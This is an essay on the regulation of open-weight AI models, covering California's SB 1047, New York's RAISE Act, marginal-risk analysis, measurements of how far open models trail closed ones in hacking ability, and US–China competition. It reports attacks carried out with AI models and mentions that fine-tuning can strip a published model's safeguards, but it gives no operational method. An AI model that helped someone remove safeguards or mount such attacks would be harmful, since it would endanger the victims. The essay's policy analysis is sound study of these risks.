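Two parts of the bill mattered especially for open weights. The first required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The June 2024 version applied this to "a covered model" and to all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Supporters read it as covering only copies that the developer still held. But the words about control applied only to the derivatives, so the requirement could also be read as covering copies of the original model on other people's computers, which the developer could not shut down.

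The other was the treatment of derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer had to consider what these might do. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than that became the developer of a new one and took over responsibility for it. OpenAI can monitor how customers fine-tune its models on its servers, but Meta would have had to anticipate what anyone might do with the weights.

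The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which strengthened the bill, doubted that this was possible. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. It also noted that OpenAI told customers a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training, yet the bill held the first developer responsible until someone had added nearly a third of the minimum training computation for a covered model. The committee responded by letting a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the thresholds from 2027. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but whoever published the weights would have to deal with the problem for the first few years.

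### The letters against the bill

In its letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz attacked nearly everything in the bill. The firm argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, that existing law already punished the crimes the bill was meant to prevent, and that hackers could exploit a mandatory shutdown mechanism. It objected to making developers certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and even to an advisory committee on open-source AI, whose guidelines it said could only add to the burdens on open models.

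One of its arguments misreads the bill. To show that the law would soon catch start-ups, the firm quoted the clause on fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and wrote that "at least three existing models" exceeded this threshold. A footnote named them as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But the firm was counting operations used in original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶, and Llama 3.1 405B had used only 38% of that. The fine-tuning clause applied only if the starting model was already covered, and no publicly released model was. Wiener had pointed this out in his letter of 1 July, to which the firm was replying.

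Andreessen Horowitz could have made a better argument from an estimate it cited, that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. The $100 million condition would still have excluded most start-ups. The firm answered that several companies it backed had raised more than that, but the condition applied to the cost of one training run, not to the money a company had raised.

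The letter also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) traces this to a misreading of "developer", which the bill reserved for those who did the original training or very large amounts of fine-tuning. The firm was right, however, that the words about control in the shutdown clause did not apply to "a covered model", and Brookings accepts that the wording was ambiguous.

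Six days later Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener in a very different tone. They supported the bill's goals, praised its plan for a public computing cluster and described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". They asked Wiener to define the "reasonable assurance" of safety that developers had to give, to reconsider the duty to test for what derivatives might do, and to make the new agency review its thresholds regularly. They also wanted a wider definition of open-source AI that included models released with some restrictions. The Open Source Initiative had been resisting Meta's use of the term in that way, but the three organisations suggested that Wiener consult it on the wording.

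The three organisations compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison makes the bill seem broader than it was. SB 1047 covered mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, and it excluded harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere. The bill's supporters feared that a future model would give criminals expertise, which a word processor does not. The organisations were more convincing on derivatives, where the Assembly committee had already admitted a similar doubt.

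The AI Alliance had opposed the bill since May. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the Alliance argued in an open letter that SB 1047 would penalise companies for opening their models, since they have little or no control over a model once others have downloaded it. In a later statement, the Alliance said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but favoured a veto and, unlike Mozilla, proposed no changes to the text. Its position on the bill was close to that of Andreessen Horowitz, though its language was closer to Mozilla's.

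Meta also lobbied on its own. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports Meta's argument that developers would stop publishing models because they feared being liable for everything others did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, although California had not enacted the bill.

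Companies with closed models did not behave as the capture theory predicted. Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and OpenAI came out against the bill in August. Anthropic offered its support if Wiener amended the bill, and later wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. If the leading laboratories had been stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt open competitors, SB 1047 was a good opportunity, but two of the three that LeCun had accused of this opposed it. Their opposition does not entirely disprove the accusation, because they may have wanted a federal licence that they could help to design.

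### Wiener's amendments and the veto

Wiener had answered the critics at length before the August letters arrived, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He rejected the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, writing that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He pointed out that people harmed by any model, large or small, could already sue under ordinary law, and that large laboratories had publicly promised to do the testing he wanted to require. He said he had never meant the shutdown requirement to cover models outside a developer's control, and he complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal.

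He then gave up a good deal. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund:

- Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division.
- He replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries.
- Nobody would become a developer by fine-tuning unless they spent at least $10 million on it, a floor that no agency could change.
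- A developer would answer for a harm only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" it. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help, the developer would not be liable.
- Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), also limits the shutdown duty to a covered model "controlled by a developer". That settled the most widespread complaint from the open-source side. The duty to consider derivatives remained, and Brookings noted that a jury might find it unreasonable to publish a model with dangerous abilities and no restrictions. The concern about legal pressure on releasing weights was therefore partly justified, though existing law might already have exerted much of that pressure.

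The amendments did not win over the moderate critics. After the legislature passed the bill in late August, by 29 votes to 9 in the Senate, Mozilla (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the "serious harms" the bill might do to open source. Wiener had by then removed both the agency whose discretion worried Mozilla and the phrase Mozilla had asked him to define. Mozilla's position was consistent, since it had said from the beginning that its concerns included the bill's "fundamental structure", but it ended up on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz in pressing the governor.

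Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

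Newsom did not mention open source or weights. Campaigners may have influenced him in private, and his preference for judging a model by its use resembles IBM's precision regulation. But his main objection, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, could support a stricter law than SB 1047. A regulator who accepted it would have to look at many of the open-weight models that Wiener had deliberately left alone. Newsom also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he convened a group of experts to advise on new rules. Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

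### New York's RAISE Act

The AI Alliance made much the same case in 2025 against New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a letter to legislative leaders, the Alliance warned that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state. It again objected to liability for uses that developers could not control, and called the number of training operations an outdated measure.

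The legislature passed the bill that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, the narrower law that Wiener had meanwhile gotten passed in California. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the provision most threatening to open weights, but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

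## The case for limits, and the evidence on the disputed points

Several people who wanted limits on open weights had helped create modern AI. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when it promised to share its research. In March 2023, after the company had kept most technical details of GPT-4 secret, he told The Verge about its old policy, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become extremely powerful, and thought that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing it was "just not wise". He also admitted that competition was, for the moment, a bigger reason for OpenAI's secrecy than safety.

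Geoffrey Hinton compared publishing large models to selling nuclear weapons at RadioShack, an American chain of electronics shops. Yoshua Bengio, a longtime supporter of open source, still favoured it for weaker models, but he did not think the head of one company should decide alone whether to publish a dangerous one. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, wanted governments to license developers and new releases to stop until developers met safety requirements. On 29 September 2023, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office accused the company of "irreversible proliferation", a phrase that recalls nuclear arms control.

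Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the argument most fully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wrote that a release has no "undo" function. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a criminal exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. People with enough skill and computing power can also train away a published model's safeguards.

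Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm, both in ordinary software and in AI. They thought the balance would shift because flaws in a model take longer to find than flaws in software and are harder to repair. They conceded that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as helping with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. For models that were, they recommended releasing in stages and giving vetted researchers special access. They expected governments would have to enforce safety measures, possibly through licensing.

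These alternatives would preserve some of the benefits of openness, but the developer would still decide who studies its model and for how long. Companies with closed models regularly retire old versions, and then nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on them.

### The marginal-risk test

An irreversible release is a concern only if it adds to the danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing this by marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the explanation is already on Wikipedia. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company.

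Their test has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then assesses how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences would work against it. The analyst can estimate what open models add only after these three steps. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

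Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, offered no evidence of marginal risk. None of the six could therefore show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that this did not make the studies wrong.

They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model. They judged the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, with documented harm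 to victims. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so there was no realistic way to withdraw them. That case supports Seger and colleagues' warning, although it involved image generators rather than Llama.

Kapoor and colleagues set aside the possibility of AI escaping human control, which is central to Hinton's and Bengio's worries, and acknowledged that their test cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the baseline, which they took to be a world without open models. A developer who instead compares a new model with the open models already available may find that each release adds little risk, even if a long series of them adds a great deal.

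### The government's decision to wait

The Commerce Department adopted the idea of marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report Biden had ordered. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. This advice went against those who wanted immediate limits, and also against Andreessen's view that open models should never face regulatory barriers.

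NTIA admitted that proof of danger might arrive only after developers had built or released the models in question. Regulators can't recall released weights as they can most products, so the advice to wait was safe only if the government had some warning. Closed models could provide that warning because they usually acquire new abilities first. NTIA therefore wanted the government to measure how long open models took to catch up.

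### Hacking ability and the lag behind closed models

By 2026 researchers were measuring that lag, particularly for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June. CAISI reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI compared the general ability of the best open and closed models, and in October its *Open-weight models* added a comparison of hacking skills that included Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

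| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

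The CAISI figures are the number of months between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed model it most resembled. The groups used different tests, so the table does not prove that the gap is still closing. It suggests that the public can download models with most of the abilities of the best closed models within about half a year of those models' release.

In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American AI company reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The House Homeland Security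 Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

The same report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If those accounts are right, they weaken the reassurance Kapoor and colleagues offered in early 2024, when they knew of no similar successful attack. They do not establish the marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about thirty organisations. But Anthropic could ban the accounts involved, which DeepSeek cannot do to someone running its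 model on a private machine.

The remaining danger depends on what defenders can do during the lag. Software companies can find and repair many flaws in half a year, especially if they get early access to the closed models. Developing vaccines and expanding hospital capacity take much longer. On present evidence, published weights add some risk in hacking and a good deal in sexual imagery, but it is still unclear how much they add in biology. Researchers could narrow that uncertainty, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the tools people already have.

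### Who gains from the rules

LeCun and Andreessen had argued that the leading AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined this idea in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, using 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers counted industry influence as regulatory capture whether it made rules too weak or too strict.

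Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Another cited industry attempts to weaken the European AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold. Most of the experts thought that no one had yet captured American AI policy.

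Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation suits their own interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, and one by Sam Altman. The sample was small and mostly from think tanks, advocacy groups and universities, so it can't show what companies privately wanted. But the study shows that people who followed AI policy closely and didn't work for the developers mostly worried about the opposite of what LeCun and Andreessen described.

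The accusation was made again in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, thought closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Closed developers stand to gain from such scrutiny, but within weeks OpenAI signed an industry letter against restricting open weights. It had also opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

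Open weights can spread power even if the theory about motives is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave and make it easier to compete in the market for products built on AI. They did not expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power and specialised chips. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so everyone else depends on one of them choosing to publish its weights.

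### Meta's changes of course

That choice can change quickly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model after a costly reorganisation of its AI work, without publishing the weights. Quartz called this a departure from the Llama releases and reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta had used other developers' open models, including Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help train Muse Spark.

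Four months later Zuckerberg was campaigning for openness again. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model designed to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered. The same day, Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

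Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it published a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It announced the model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model under a new name. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

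By then, however, Meta had recently launched a stronger model than Muse Spark 1.2, called Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In July 2024 Meta had published its largest and most capable model. Its policy in late 2026 was closer to the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, although commercial motives could explain it just as well.

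Users benefit from the fact that a release cannot be undone. After Meta changed its mind in April, people who had already downloaded Llama could still run and alter it. But they lost any assurance of a successor, and a company that builds its products on open weights needs successors to keep up.

### Open weights and China

In 2023 and 2024, opponents of regulation often invoked China. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies told policymakers that rules would make America lose an "AI arms race". LeCun had expected openness to keep Americans ahead.

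By late 2026 the United States still had the strongest models, but they were closed, and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it appeared, and in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook it in CAISI's tests of hacking. Restrictive laws cannot explain why American companies fell behind in open models, because the United States never banned publishing weights or required a license to do so. Most leading American developers made more money by selling access to their models.

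Open American models gave Chinese developers some help. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. But closed models helped them too. A White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Distillation trains one model on another's answers and does not require access to the other model's weights. Zuckerberg was therefore partly right that secrecy would not keep American advances from China, though he was thinking of stolen weights rather than distillation.

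Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, among them Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google also signed, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) notes that OpenAI signed later. Their interests had diverged over earlier rules, but a possible ban was a simple thing for them all to oppose.

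The signatories conceded that once weights are released, they are "beyond the original developer's control". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They did not mention China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute and many American companies wanted to keep using them.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days later that called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, and that a Chinese model trained in secret for the army could be more dangerous than any published one. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests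 for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he feared, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted models tested before release to resolve such questions. This is a reasonable way to avoid judging every open model in advance, but it does not settle what happens when a model fails. If the government can then forbid publication, the test works much like the licences that open-weight campaigners opposed in 2023. Amodei also recognised that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

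In Congress, debate shifted to competing with Chinese open models. By September, legislators were advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The two House committees released their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation in which they looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open model could compete on both price and performance.

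The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. But an open-weight model is harder to trace than equipment, because developers can rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also warned that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, much as Meta's had since Llama 2. They warned too that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

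*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their recommendations, which include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The initiative would give businesses an alternative, as Zuckerberg had urged in August, but it would not prevent Chinese use of American models. Wang expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered its adoption abroad good.
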